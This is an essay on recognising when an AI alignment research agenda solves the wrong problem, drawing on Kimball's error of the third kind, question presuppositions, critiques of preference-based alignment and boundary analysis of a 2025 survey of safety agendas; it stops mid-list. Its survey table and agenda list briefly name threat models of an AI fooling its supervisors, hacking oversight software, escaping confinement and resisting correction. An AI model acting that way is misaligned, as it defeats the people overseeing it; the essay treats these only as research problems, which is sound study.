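# How to Tell When an Alignment Research Agenda Is Solving the Wrong Problem

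## What it means to solve the wrong problem

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend or value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that systems should keep doing what people want as they become more capable. It says alignment can fail because developers don't correctly specify what they want, or because a system learns to pursue something else even when the specification is right.

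Most alignment researchers work on only part of the problem, within a research agenda, which is a sustained line of work with its own definition of the problem, its own method and a reason why solving the problem would help. These definitions differ more than the shared name suggests. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the problem as a gap between what developers want and the proxy, the measurable stand-in that training rewards. The gap closes when a sound proof checker grades proofs of a precisely stated theorem, because training then rewards what developers want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that researchers cannot solve alignment once and for all, because it depends on a changing environment, and that technical alignment would not be enough for safety anyway. If that is right, a complete theory of proxies could still leave much of the danger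 in place.

So an agenda can fail although its solutions work. Statisticians have had a name for this since the 1950s.

### The error of the third kind

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference or effect. A Type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a Type II error is failing to reject it when it is false. *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches* (Adams and Hester, 2013) gives a medical example in which a Type I error is finding a disease the patient does not have and a Type II error is missing one the patient has.

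*Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) defines an error of the third kind as "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called this definition "almost ludicrous" and then showed competent people committing the error. They compute correctly and answer the question the client asked, but that question has little bearing on what the client needs to know.

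In Kimball's first example, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to estimate a distribution of particle sizes, which he was willing to assume was normal. His method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7. He brought a busy statistician nineteen numbers, falling from 25.6 to 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance when the lower end of the sample was missing. Statisticians call this the problem of the truncated normal distribution, and the statistician gave him a reprint on it, which left both men satisfied.

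The engineer got as far as a table in the reprint, where one of the statistics he had computed fell far outside the table's range. He found no mistake in his arithmetic and reluctantly went back. Kimball does not name the statistic, but a common method shows how these numbers would fall outside such a table. It takes each value's distance from the cut-off, then divides the mean of the squared distances by the square of the mean distance. For a normal distribution with its lower end cut off, this ratio is always below 2, but the engineer's numbers give about 4.8.

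In a second, longer conversation, the engineer described how he had made his measurements. He had mixed the material into a liquid and let it settle. Large particles sink faster than small ones, so Stokes' law converts the time elapsed into a diameter, *d*, and the fall in concentration gives the percentage of particles larger than *d*. The engineer had therefore fixed the diameters by choosing when to measure. His nineteen numbers were these diameters, and the last ten run from 1.6 to 0.7 in even steps of 0.1, which would be unlikely in a random sample. The random quantities were the percentages, which he had not brought. The right method was probit analysis, which fits a curve to percentages observed at chosen levels. With that method, the missing small particles do little more than make the estimates less precise.

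The reprint and the engineer's purpose were both sound, but the problem statement that connected them was mistaken.

He was also lucky, because the table gave him a warning. In another of Kimball's cases, a researcher telephoned a friend to ask how to compare two correlation coefficients. The friend suggested a standard test, which gave no trouble. The friend learned only at a later seminar that the two correlations shared a variable and came from the same observations, so the test did not apply. Kimball concludes that people hear only about the errors of this kind that get corrected, and that many more must stay hidden. A handful of consulting stories cannot show how many more, but it is harder to dispute that the known cases are a selected sample.

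### Why the probability is hard to estimate

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, restated Kimball's error as a probability, the chance that an analyst has solved one problem when a different one needed solving. They formally examine how the value of a problem state changes as the analyst varies its conceptualization across a set of basic representations, and they formulate the error as a constrained maximization problem. Later accounts of the term's origin and meaning vary. Meckler and Boal (2020), in *Decision errors, organizational iatrogenesis, and errors of the seventh kind*, credit it to a 1972 paper by Mitroff and Betz, fifteen years after Kimball, and extend the list of errors to seven kinds. Some public health writers use the term for seeking causes at the wrong level.

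A statistician can hold the Type I error rate at 5 percent because the null hypothesis, together with a model of the data, implies what chance alone would produce. This calculation takes the formulation of the problem as given. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, make the same point about experiments. The usual checks on validity apply once the researcher has settled the theory, the variables, the population and what counts as an observation. They call Type I and Type II errors tactical and the Type III error strategic.

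No comparable model covers the choice between formulations. In *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, Kilmann and Mitroff (1979) liken that choice to picking a whole decision tree, whereas Type I and Type II errors concern the choice of a branch. They say it would be nice to have a statistic that indicated the correct definition, but there is none, and "only subjective estimates" are possible. Mitroff and Bonoma do describe a criterion for choosing between two viewpoints, but its inputs are the decision maker's own beliefs about each. The estimated risk of solving the wrong problem can also be low even when the right formulation is missing from the set under comparison, and refining the calculation doesn't fix this.

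The probability is still useful for deciding where to put effort. Adams and Hester treat formulation, analysis and action as stages in a series, so an error at any stage lowers the chance of a correct solution. In an invented example, the chance of success is 0.5 for formulation, 0.95 for analysis and 0.9 for action, assuming in each case that the earlier stages succeeded. The chance that all three succeed is then about 0.43. Better statistics that raise the analysis figure to 0.99 would bring the overall chance to 0.45, while raising the formulation figure to 0.7 would bring it to 0.60.

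### Four layers of an agenda

Kimball's engineer had a sound aim and a sound reprint, but made a mistake in getting from one to the other. An agenda has the same parts, and it helps to separate four layers: the aim, the problem formulation, the method and the result. Suppose researchers want to stop an AI model from misleading its users. They build a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and flags statements that the model represents as false.

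| Layer | In the example | An error at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: what the work is for | Users should not be misled | The people most in need of protection are outsiders whom the model deceives on a user's behalf |
| Problem formulation: what is to be solved, in what object, from what supposed cause, with what test of success | Find a signal inside one model that separates what it represents as true from what it represents as false | The model misleads mostly through omissions and selective truths |
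| Method: how the researchers attack the problem | Train a classifier on labelled sentences | The classifier picks up the sentences' wording and misses the signal |
| Result: what they find | The probe is right about 95 percent of new sentences | Some test sentences were also in the training data, so the figure is too high |

A thought experiment distinguishes a mistaken formulation from a failure in the layers below it, such as data or training. If the researchers had a perfect probe and the model misled users by omission, those users would be as badly off as before, and cleaner data or better training would not have helped them. The formulation is mistaken in this case because solving the problem would not serve the aim that led people to choose it. If a perfect probe would have protected users and the researchers merely failed to build one, they formulated the problem correctly but failed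 to solve it. The two cases can look much alike from outside, since users end up misled in both.

Alignment research is more vulnerable to badly formulated problems than most engineering. As *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out, nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty evaluations and probes, and then judge how relevant the findings are. That judgement is part of formulating the problem, and a careful experiment does not supply it. The paper also warns that mis-modelled correlations can make an overall safety assessment catastrophically flawed even when every individual piece of evidence is correct. This is a mistake in combining evidence, so it is better described as related to the Type III error than as an instance of it. But a reviewer who checked the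 results one at a time would miss both kinds of mistake.

### Situations, problems and three corrections

Formulations have to come from somewhere. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, follows the philosopher John Dewey and the systems theorist Russell Ackoff in separating a problem situation from a problem. The situation is a diffuse worry, a sense that something is wrong. A problem is what people abstract from it by analysis. Dunn's example is the rising water in Florida's canals. An analyst can turn the worry into an equation that relates the water's height to the number of spillways and the level of the holding pools. It looks like a well-structured problem. It also leaves out that residents disagree about how fast the sea is rising and that some of them refuse to pay for spillways, so the equation could be accurate and settle nothing. (Dunn's boundary analysis, a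 way of finding the range of rival formulations, starts from such disagreements.)

When a solution disappoints, Dunn distinguishes three ways to go back:

- **Resolving** means analysing a correctly structured problem again, to reduce errors of calibration. The probe's makers remove the duplicated sentences and adjust its threshold.
- **Unsolving** means abandoning a solution that rests on the wrong formulation, and returning to structure the problem again. The makers withdraw a probe already in use, because catching false statements was not protecting users.
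- **Dissolving** means abandoning the incorrectly formulated problem itself and starting the process anew. The makers stop looking for a signal of falsehood and go back to how users come to be misled.

Unsolving and dissolving are similar, since both lead back to structuring the problem. In practice, unsolving requires people to give up a solution that they may have spent years on and that may do exactly what they built it to do, whereas they can dissolve a problem before they have solved anything. Dunn credits the three terms to Ackoff, but the terms vary between sources. *Problem Dissolving*, a chapter of a book that Ackoff co-wrote, lists absolution, resolution, solution and dissolution, where absolution means ignoring a problem and hoping for the best.

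### Whether any problem is right in itself

One objection is that a problem can't be wrong if people make problems by abstracting them from situations. Dunn writes that problems "do not exist apart from the humans who sense and analyze them". Rittel and Webber (1973) go further in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They argue that in a pluralistic society nobody can point to an undisputable public good, and that policies that respond to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false".

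A story told by both Dunn and Kilmann and Mitroff somewhat weakens the objection. People in a building, an office block in Dunn's version and a hotel in the other, complain about long waits for the elevators. Engineers propose faster elevators or more of them, at great expense. Someone else thinks people are bored and suggests mirrors in the lobbies, and the complaints fade. Dunn traces the story to one of Ackoff's fables, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. Dunn concludes that the engineers had formulated the wrong problem, but that depends on whose goal is the standard. If the manager wants the complaints to stop, the mirrors solve the right problem. But the elevators are as slow as before, so a tenant who keeps arriving late for meetings would side with the engineers.

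A problem formulation is wrong, relative to a stated aim, when solving it would not serve that aim. Stating the aim answers the objection, because this definition does not require problems to exist apart from people. Kilmann and Mitroff define a problem as a discrepancy between what is and what could or should be. People decide what should be, but whether solving a given problem would close the gap is then a question of fact, and they can get it wrong. In Kimball's example, the engineer had fixed the diameters himself, regardless of what he and the statistician believed about them.

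The reply leaves open whose aim counts. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) observes that the usual description of alignment, acting in accordance with human intentions or values, does not specify what or whose values are the proper target. Two groups with different aims can disagree about whether an agenda is solving the right problem without either being mistaken about any fact.

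It also lets researchers excuse a failure by claiming a narrower aim afterwards. The makers of the disappointing probe can say they only meant to catch outright falsehoods, and they did succeed at that. Unless they stated their aim beforehand, nobody can show that it was broader.

Solving the wrong problem can also be a matter of degree. A probe that catches outright lies but misses omissions does some good, and whether to call its formulation wrong or merely incomplete depends on what else the same people could have worked on. Mitroff and Featheringham's approach, which compares the value of a situation under different representations, suits such cases better than a yes-or-no judgment.

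Dunn holds that problems do not stay solved, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* treats alignment as a challenge that evolves with its environment. A formulation that served its aim when a model only answered questions may stop serving it once the model can send messages and spend money.

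## Writing down the problem an agenda assumes

Nobody can notice that a formulation has stopped serving its aim unless someone has written down the formulation and the conditions it depends on. Published papers often don't do this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values. That figure is approximate, because annotators agreed on this item only about three-quarters of the time and the sample started from four well-known papers on training models from human judgements. But even if the true figure were much lower, many readers would still have to guess which problem a paper had solved.

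The remedy is to write the agenda as one explicit question with five parts: the aim, the object, the supposed cause of the trouble, the conditions and the test of success. The lie-detecting probe came with most of these parts. Suppose a bank wants it for a customer chatbot, and the aim is for customers to have true beliefs about their accounts. We still have to add the conditions, which are short answers in English from a model that nobody has trained to evade the probe. The full question is then, "Given that customers form false beliefs because the chatbot states what it represents as false, what signal in its internal activity would let us sort 95 percent of its short English answers, if nobody trains it to evade the probe?"

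This is clumsy, but readers can now challenge every clause. The next step is to assume complete success and trace what must happen from there to reach the aim. First, the probe flags a statement. Second, someone who can act on the flag must see it in time and withhold or correct the statement. Third, that statement must be what would have misled the customer. The second step fails if nobody at the bank reads the flags, and the third fails if the chatbot misleads mainly by omission.

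### What a question takes for granted

Some assumptions are part of the question itself. A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. This is the standard definition, which the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel gave in 1976 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions* sets out. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. Someone who denies this gives a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count among the question's direct answers. Research tends to exclude corrective answers in a similar way. For example, a competition that ranks estimates of a quantity gives entrants no way to submit the finding that the quantity does not exist.

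Given this definition, one way to find an agenda's presuppositions is to write out several rival answers to its question and look for what they all entail. For example, every answer to "How can developers solve alignment once and for all?" entails that developers can solve it once and for all, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* denies.

When a presupposition is false, better methods do not help. Kepler required any theory of the heavens to explain why there are exactly six planets, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen mentions in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*. Kepler's own answer fitted the planets' spheres around the five regular solids, which leaves room for six spheres. He was right that there are only five such solids. But there are more than six planets, so no refinement of the geometry could have made his answer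 true. (Newton declined to answer the question at all.)

Like Kepler, Kimball's engineer asked a question with a false presupposition, since he did not have the random sample it assumed. Checking presuppositions would catch his mistake. The question about the probe may well have a true answer, so catching the mistake there requires tracing the steps.

An agenda also assumes a cause of the problem, which is its answer to a why-question. Sylvain Bromberger argued in 1966 that "Why is it the case that *p*?" presupposes *p*, and that the correct answer depends on a general rule and its exceptions. His example is that no gas expands unless, for instance, its temperature rises while its pressure stays constant. The rule treats not expanding as the default, so when a gas does expand, the explanation is the exception that applied. Assuming a cause therefore also means assuming a default. Researchers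 who ask why a chatbot misleads people tend to treat honesty as its normal state and look for whatever disturbed it. Someone who thinks a text predictor has no such normal state would first ask why it is ever honest.

An answer can meet Bromberger's conditions without identifying the right cause. He wanted to rule out, for example, explaining a pole's 40-foot height by a taut 50-foot wire that runs from its top to a point 30 feet from its base. Anyone can calculate the height from the wire, but the wire doesn't make the pole that tall. Paul Teller showed in 1974 that this explanation meets the conditions if it is slightly reworded to describe where such a wire *would* touch the ground. Likewise, a feature of a model may predict its failures perfectly without causing them.

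### Rather than what?

Van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel independently argued in the early 1980s that a why-question is incomplete until it has a contrast. Garfinkel's example is an apocryphal story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a blog post on explanation in science, retells it. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said it was because that's where the money is. His answer has the structure of a Type III error because it explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, corner shops, when the priest wanted to know why he robbed rather than earning an honest living.

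Van Fraassen represents a why-question with a topic, a contrast class and a relation of relevance. The topic is the fact to be explained, the contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives, and the relation of relevance fixes whether the asker wants a cause, a motive, a function or something else. The question presupposes that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that something relevant favours the topic over them. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis and one of them, John, develops paresis, a later complication that strikes at random. There may be no answer to why John developed paresis rather than the other nine. If we keep the same topic but compare John with Bill and Sarah, who never had syphilis, the answer is that he had the disease and they did not.

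An agenda can run into the same difficulty when it tries to explain a difference that arose by chance. Developers might train ten copies of a model, identical except for their random starting points, and find that one copy starts flattering its users. Chance may be the only explanation for why this copy did so and the others did not. But if copies trained without a reward for pleasing users never flatter anyone, the reward explains the difference between those copies and the one that flatters, and developers can act on that.

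Not everyone accepts that contrasts are a separate ingredient. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) defends the view that "Why *P*?" and "Why *P* rather than *Q*?" can have equivalent readings. If that is right, the alternatives belong in a full statement of *P*, so researchers still have to write them down.

### One name for several problems

The phrase "the alignment problem" makes all this harder, because people use it for different questions. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, lists six:

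- preventing a takeover by AI agents that come to pursue goals of their own;
- making AI systems' information processing or reasoning intelligible to people;
- making AI systems good at solving problems as the user or designer specifies them;
- ensuring that AI systems strengthen human agency and don't erode it;
- getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function;
- ensuring that AI systems lead to good outcomes for society in the long term.

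Anyone who treats one of these as central relies on a theory of how it relates to the other five. Grietzer's example is task reliability. Many mainstream AI researchers consider steady progress on it to be alignment work, while people in the core AI risk community dismiss it as capabilities research with a safety label. Each side has a view on whether reliability makes takeover less likely, and Grietzer wants both to state theirs.

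The essay then describes one such theory, the "Berkeley Model", which Grietzer associates with the CHAI research group at UC Berkeley in the late 2010s. It divides advanced AI agents into those that have a human utility function and those with a motive to take over. On this view, learning human values is effectively necessary for avoiding takeover and effectively sufficient for a good future. Grietzer denies both claims. People treat their friends with care without fully knowing their values or life plans, so complete knowledge doesn't look necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because a system could understand human values without caring about them. The friendship example is only suggestive, since friends share a great deal that an AI system may lack, but the objection about sufficiency is hard to answer.

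Grietzer's essay also acknowledges that its own approach, which focuses on the institutions that build and use AI, assumes advanced AI will be at least minimally controllable. Otherwise, it would not much matter who was in charge of the AI.

One reader replied that "alignment" is useful as a broad label, much as "ethics" covers everything from organ allocation to the meaning of moral terms. That seems right for the name of a field, but the label works less well when a paper reports progress on "alignment" and readers credit it with progress on a different item on the list from the one it addressed.

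Choosing one item still leaves open what would count as solving it. A society can avoid takeover, for example, by never building superintelligent agents, at least while that restraint lasts. If it builds them and prevents takeover but gets nothing useful from them, it loses the benefits. A more demanding standard is to prevent takeover, obtain the main benefits of superintelligence and get some of those benefits from the potentially dangerous agents themselves. Even this standard does not require the agents to share human values, since people might control them and still get good work out of them. Shared values become essential if the standard is an AI system that people would happily give unlimited power.

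The test of success depends on several things, including what the system can do, what it must never do, and what work people need from it. It also depends on how much worse a safe method may be than riskier ones, how sure people need to be that the method worked, and whether it has to keep working on more capable systems. Two agendas that differ only on the last point may address very different problems.

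### A worked example: preferences as a utility function

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes a person prefers. Much alignment research tries to learn such a function, or a related one called a reward function, from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to give outputs scores that predict those judgments, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that score highly. Smart and colleagues found that 82 percent of the papers they reviewed used preferences as a proxy for values and 87 percent used utility maximisation in some form, though both would be expected in papers that cite the founding work on RLHF.

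Written out, the question is roughly this: which utility function do a person's choices approximately maximise, so that an AI system maximising the same function will act as the person values? Rival answers name different functions, and they all entail that:

- the person's choices come close to maximising something, apart from random error;
- a single scale covers everything the person cares about;
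- the function holds across the times and situations in which the system will act.

The step from "solved" to "aim served" adds a fourth assumption, that satisfying people's preferences is a way of respecting their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes all four.

They start with the usual model of error, in which the probability of a choice *c* is

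$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here *U* is utility, 𝔼 is the expected value, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ by one unit of utility, the person picks the better one 50 percent of the time when β is 0, about 73 percent when it is 1, and over 99 percent when it is 5. But human errors are often systematic. For example, people choose differently depending on how the same outcomes are described, and adjusting β cannot reproduce that.

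It is hard to learn the errors from the data as well, because replacing *U* with −*U* and β with −β in the formula leaves every probability the same. Someone who imperfectly pursues what they want makes the same choices as someone who wants the opposite and imperfectly avoids it. Researchers sensibly rule out the second reading by requiring β to be positive, but they can't infer that requirement from the choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities by treating errors as the result of using limited time and thought reasonably.

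The single scale has trouble with hard choices. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. This person may prefer neither, but that need not mean the options are equally good. If they were equal, adding a slightly better flat to the offer abroad would make the person prefer to move. If the person still has no preference, yet would obviously take the better flat over the worse one in the same country, no assignment of numbers fits all three judgements. Software that fits a utility function will return one anyway, without the warning Kimball's engineer had from a number that fell outside the table.

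The assumption that preferences are stable over time fails in more than one way. A standard reward function adds up a score for each step, so keeping £50 gets the same score whether or not the person promised to repay it, unless the designers include the promise in the description of the situation. A utility function over whole histories can include the promise, but without further limits it can also fit any behaviour, for instance by giving one to exactly what the person did and zero to everything else. People's preferences also change. If they change because the person learned a fact, a system can aim at what the person would want if better informed. It is much less clear which preferences the system should serve if the person has adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment. A system that can influence people might also shift their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

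The final step, from preferences to values, fails when people answer a narrower question than the one that matters. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are evidence of what they would enjoy, but don't settle whether the model should generate those stories. Combining many people's answers requires further assumptions. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that an AI system's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utility functions, provided that everyone, including the system, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. The theorem doesn't apply to people who can't compare some options.

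### The best case for the preference approach

A defender can point out that every useful model is false somewhere, just as a map with no hills on it still gets a driver across town. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that when people buy groceries, plan a trip or check mathematics homework, they are usually willing to trade one consideration off against another, so a single scale represents their preferences well enough. If the system's reach is also limited, a poorly learned reward function does limited damage. They add that reward functions are useful partly because they are compact, and that a full list of someone's comparisons would give little guidance in a new situation.

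The approach also allows a system to be uncertain whether it has found the right function. A system that is unsure what a person wants can treat a correction as information, and so has a reason to accept it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this uncertainty may avoid some of the dangerous incentives of utility maximisation.

The most ambitious defence is about the AI system and doesn't depend on what people are like. If rational agents must act as though they maximise expected utility, then capable AI systems will do so too, and someone should choose the function. The usual argument is that an agent that acts otherwise can be exploited. Say an agent prefers A to a slightly worse A−, and cannot compare either with B. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it started with. But Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that the agent can avoid this by refusing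 any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It then keeps B, and can still be unable to compare some options.

The defenders have some evidence. Smart and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that language models' preferences conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory as the models become more capable. Smart and colleagues reply that this is unsurprising when developers train models by methods built on rational choice theory. Even so, a system that behaves like a utility maximiser is one whatever the reason, so the finding supports worrying about its utility function, though not the claim that *people* have one.

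The critics' replacement is also less of a break than it first appears. They want general-purpose assistants to follow the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on, and they think RLHF already does something close to this. Its raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and do not report what they personally want. So a defender can keep the method and give up the description. What remains of the dispute depends on the conditions clause. For a bounded task the question about utility functions is a reasonable one. For an assistant that advises someone for years, across every part of life, its presuppositions look false often enough to matter, though the critics admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer preference gaps into AI systems at scale. (Whether language models already grasp human values, which would leave less to learn, is a separate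 matter.)

### How the exercise goes wrong

It is easy to write a statement so vague that it can't be wrong. "AI systems should act in accordance with human values" is compatible with almost any result unless someone defines the values. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper that describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. That approach still assumes that feedback can express whatever the chosen ethics requires, which someone who thinks that promises or rights can't be reduced to scores would deny. A useful check is to write down the opposite of the statement and look for a competent person who believes it. If no such person could exist, the statement is probably too vague to be useful.

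The opposite mistake is to restate the method as the problem. Any answer to "How can we train a more accurate reward model?" has to involve a reward model, and the question leaves unstated the claim that inaccurate rewards are the cause of the trouble. The engineers in the elevator story made this mistake when they asked how to speed up the elevators. You can usually catch it by asking whether a team with a completely different method could solve the stated problem. Making the question more general then helps, but only up to a point, because a few more rewrites lead back to making AI go well.

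Outsiders who write down the problem an agenda assumes can also attribute assumptions to it that it doesn't need. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their four preferentist theses as a cluster, and a researcher may rely on two of them and reject the rest. Smart and colleagues found that 91 percent of the papers they examined named no specific group whose values AI should follow, which they took as a sign that the field assumes universal values. But they also quote the team that applied RLHF to GPT-3, which wrote that its procedure matched the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". A critic who accused that team of claiming to have captured human values in general would be wrong. Showing the written question to the people whose agenda it describes, and asking which clauses they would strike out, can help catch such mistakes.

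## Collecting rival formulations and ranking their assumptions

The people behind an agenda can correct a written version of their own problem, but they are badly placed to list the problems they might have worked on instead. Those have to come from people who see something else wrong with the same situation. Dunn uses air pollution as an example. Some people blame owners chasing profits. Others reply that pollution was just as severe in socialist countries, which had no such owners, and blame managers who want promotion. Still others say companies only supply what consumers demand, such as powerful engines and air travel. Each version looks like a manageable problem, and each would lead a researcher to study different people.

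### When to stop collecting

Anyone who collects such versions has to decide when they have enough. Dunn proposes using boundary analysis, which borrows from fields such as petroleum exploration and ethnography, where researchers estimate the extent of something whose edges they can't see.

The analyst starts with a few people who have a stake in the problem, asks each of them to name the people who agree with them most and least, and repeats this with the people named until nobody names anyone new. Dunn calls this saturation sampling. The analyst then collects everyone's formulation of the problem from interviews or, if time is short, from documents, and plots the running total of different formulations against the number of people covered. The line climbs steeply at first and levels off as later people repeat what earlier ones said. Dunn expects it to go flat after 15 to 25 people. *What's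 the problem?* (2017) recommends the method to intelligence analysts and tries it on the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons in 2014.

Dunn's own case is a dispute over whether the 55 mph speed limit in the United States saved lives. Dunn used documents by 38 state officials who had to report on the effects of that limit and the later 65 mph limit. The officials disagreed sharply. Pennsylvania and New Jersey, for example, held that speed limits affected deaths, while Illinois and Idaho firmly disagreed. The documents contained 718 rival hypotheses, about 19 per official, but only 109 were unique, and the number of unique hypotheses leveled off after the 22nd official. Several of the 109 concerned the economy. In a regression model, variables that Dunn found this way, such as unemployment, industrial production and the international price of oil, explained over 80 percent of the variance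 in road deaths, while the speed limit explained about 15 percent.

Dunn concludes that the limit did relatively little to save lives, but the figures don't fully support this. The share of variance that a factor explains depends partly on how much the factor changed. Oil prices change all the time, whereas a speed limit may change twice in twenty years. A limit could prevent the same number of deaths every year and still explain almost none of the yearly variation in deaths. The figures are better evidence that officials were arguing over the limit while most of the variation came from other factors.

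Dunn also thinks rare hypotheses are worth more than common ones, because a claim that nearly everyone makes doesn't challenge what people already accept. A rare hypothesis isn't necessarily true, but an analyst who keeps only the popular ones may discard the one that would have revealed that the agenda was solving the wrong problem.

A flat curve means that the people in the sample have nothing new to add, but there may still be a formulation that none of them holds. Dunn admits in a footnote that the sampling can miss some stakeholders, though he considers this improbable. It seems more likely that a whole sample will share a blind spot. All 38 sources in the speed-limit study were officials with the same duty, and adding a few ambulance crews or car makers might have made the curve rise again. In the elevator story, someone who interviewed every elevator engineer in the country would have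 got a flat curve without hearing anyone suggest mirrors.

The plateau also depends on how the analyst groups assumptions. If "owners want profit" and "managers want promotion" both count as greed, the curve flattens sooner. The plateau can also shift when the same sources come in a different order, so it is worth plotting the curve several times, reshuffling the sources each time.

### A first sample from AI safety

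Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual survey of the field, is a convenient place to start for alignment. It sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas and describes the aims of most agendas in a sentence or two.

The reviewers also matched agendas to 13 core problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* describes each match as a "best guess" about which problems the agenda would affect if it succeeded. This is a quick version of assuming complete success and tracing what follows. The totals come from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), and one agenda can count towards several problems.

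| Core problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Systems with very different goals will want the same things, such as resources | 8 |
| A confined AI system might escape | 8 |
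| A system with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Efforts to prevent catastrophe should be fair and not concentrate power | 4 |
| Humans may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds or goals may still be unsafe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
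| The plans required may be too complex for humans to check | 0 |

The top three rows account for 79 of the 128 matches. Some problems in the bottom rows may be neglected, but others may have few matches because the review leaves out policy, where many of the people trying to stop someone else from deploying first would work. A zero can also mean that researchers don't believe the problem is real.

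The table has a worse flaw as a sample of formulations. All 13 problems belong to what the review calls "one particular view of the field", and a curve drawn from 13 fixed categories can't rise above 13. If an agenda's founders reject the whole list, the agenda is either put in a row where it doesn't belong or left out.

The short descriptions of the agendas are better raw material. The copy of the review on the forum LessWrong, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), has one for nearly every agenda. Reading through them, the curve climbs quickly:

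- Iterative alignment nudges a model towards better behaviour by optimising its output. RLHF belongs here.
- Control assumes that a model is misaligned and actively trying to get round safety measures, and looks for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.
- Scientist AI tries to avoid the risks of AI agents by building powerful models that predict the world and pursue nothing.
- Hyperstition studies start from the idea that stories about AI become training data, which then shapes how AI systems behave.
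- "Aligned to who?" starts from the fact that people, cultures and communities have different values.
- "Aligning what?" gives up the single agent as the thing to align, and looks at human–AI interactions, institutions and economic systems.

These differ in the object, the supposed cause or both. Other entries are less distinct than their names suggest. Steering, for instance, is a very different method from RLHF because it changes a model's internal representations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. But Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) gives steering the same list of assumptions, word for word, as iterative alignment. A boundary analysis would count the two as one formulation, and if an assumption fails for one, it also fails for the other. Pragmatic interpretability also uses steering, along with probes, but for a different reason. According to Shallow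 Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the hope is that these tools will quickly have a measurable effect on concrete problems, such as detecting hidden goals.

The review is only a first sample, as its compilers acknowledge. They are not specialists in most of the agendas, spent about two hours on each entry, and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper on. Researchers already favour such problems, so the review adds to an existing bias. A commenter from the team behind one entry reported that the entry's three listed papers had invented titles and that the listed critique did not seem to exist. The sample also goes out of date. Gavin wrote in an earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years.

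To continue the sampling as Dunn recommends, someone could ask each agenda's leaders which researcher disagrees with them most, then ask that researcher the same question. The critiques listed in the review would help, although its compilers found technical critiques "somewhat rare". The next people to ask should come from areas the review excludes, such as misuse, policy and AI rights.

### Sorting assumptions by importance and certainty

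Seventy agendas with ten assumptions each would give 700 assumptions, far more than anyone can investigate. Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff developed a method for companies with the same difficulty, called strategic assumption surfacing and testing. (Mitroff is the same researcher who restated Kimball's error as a probability.) Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* describes five phases:

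1. The organisers form groups of six to eight people. Members of a group should get on well with one another, but the groups should differ as much as possible in what they know and which policy they favour.
2. Each group meets separately and lists the assumptions behind the issue as it sees them. One way in is to list everybody with a stake in the outcome.
3. Each group takes every assumption and asks whether it would matter if the opposite were true. If it wouldn't, the assumption goes. The group then ranks the rest by importance and certainty and places them on a grid.
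4. The groups come together and present their grids, with only clarifying questions allowed until everyone has finished. Then they debate. Assumptions they agree on become premises, and they try to modify the contentious ones until they can agree.
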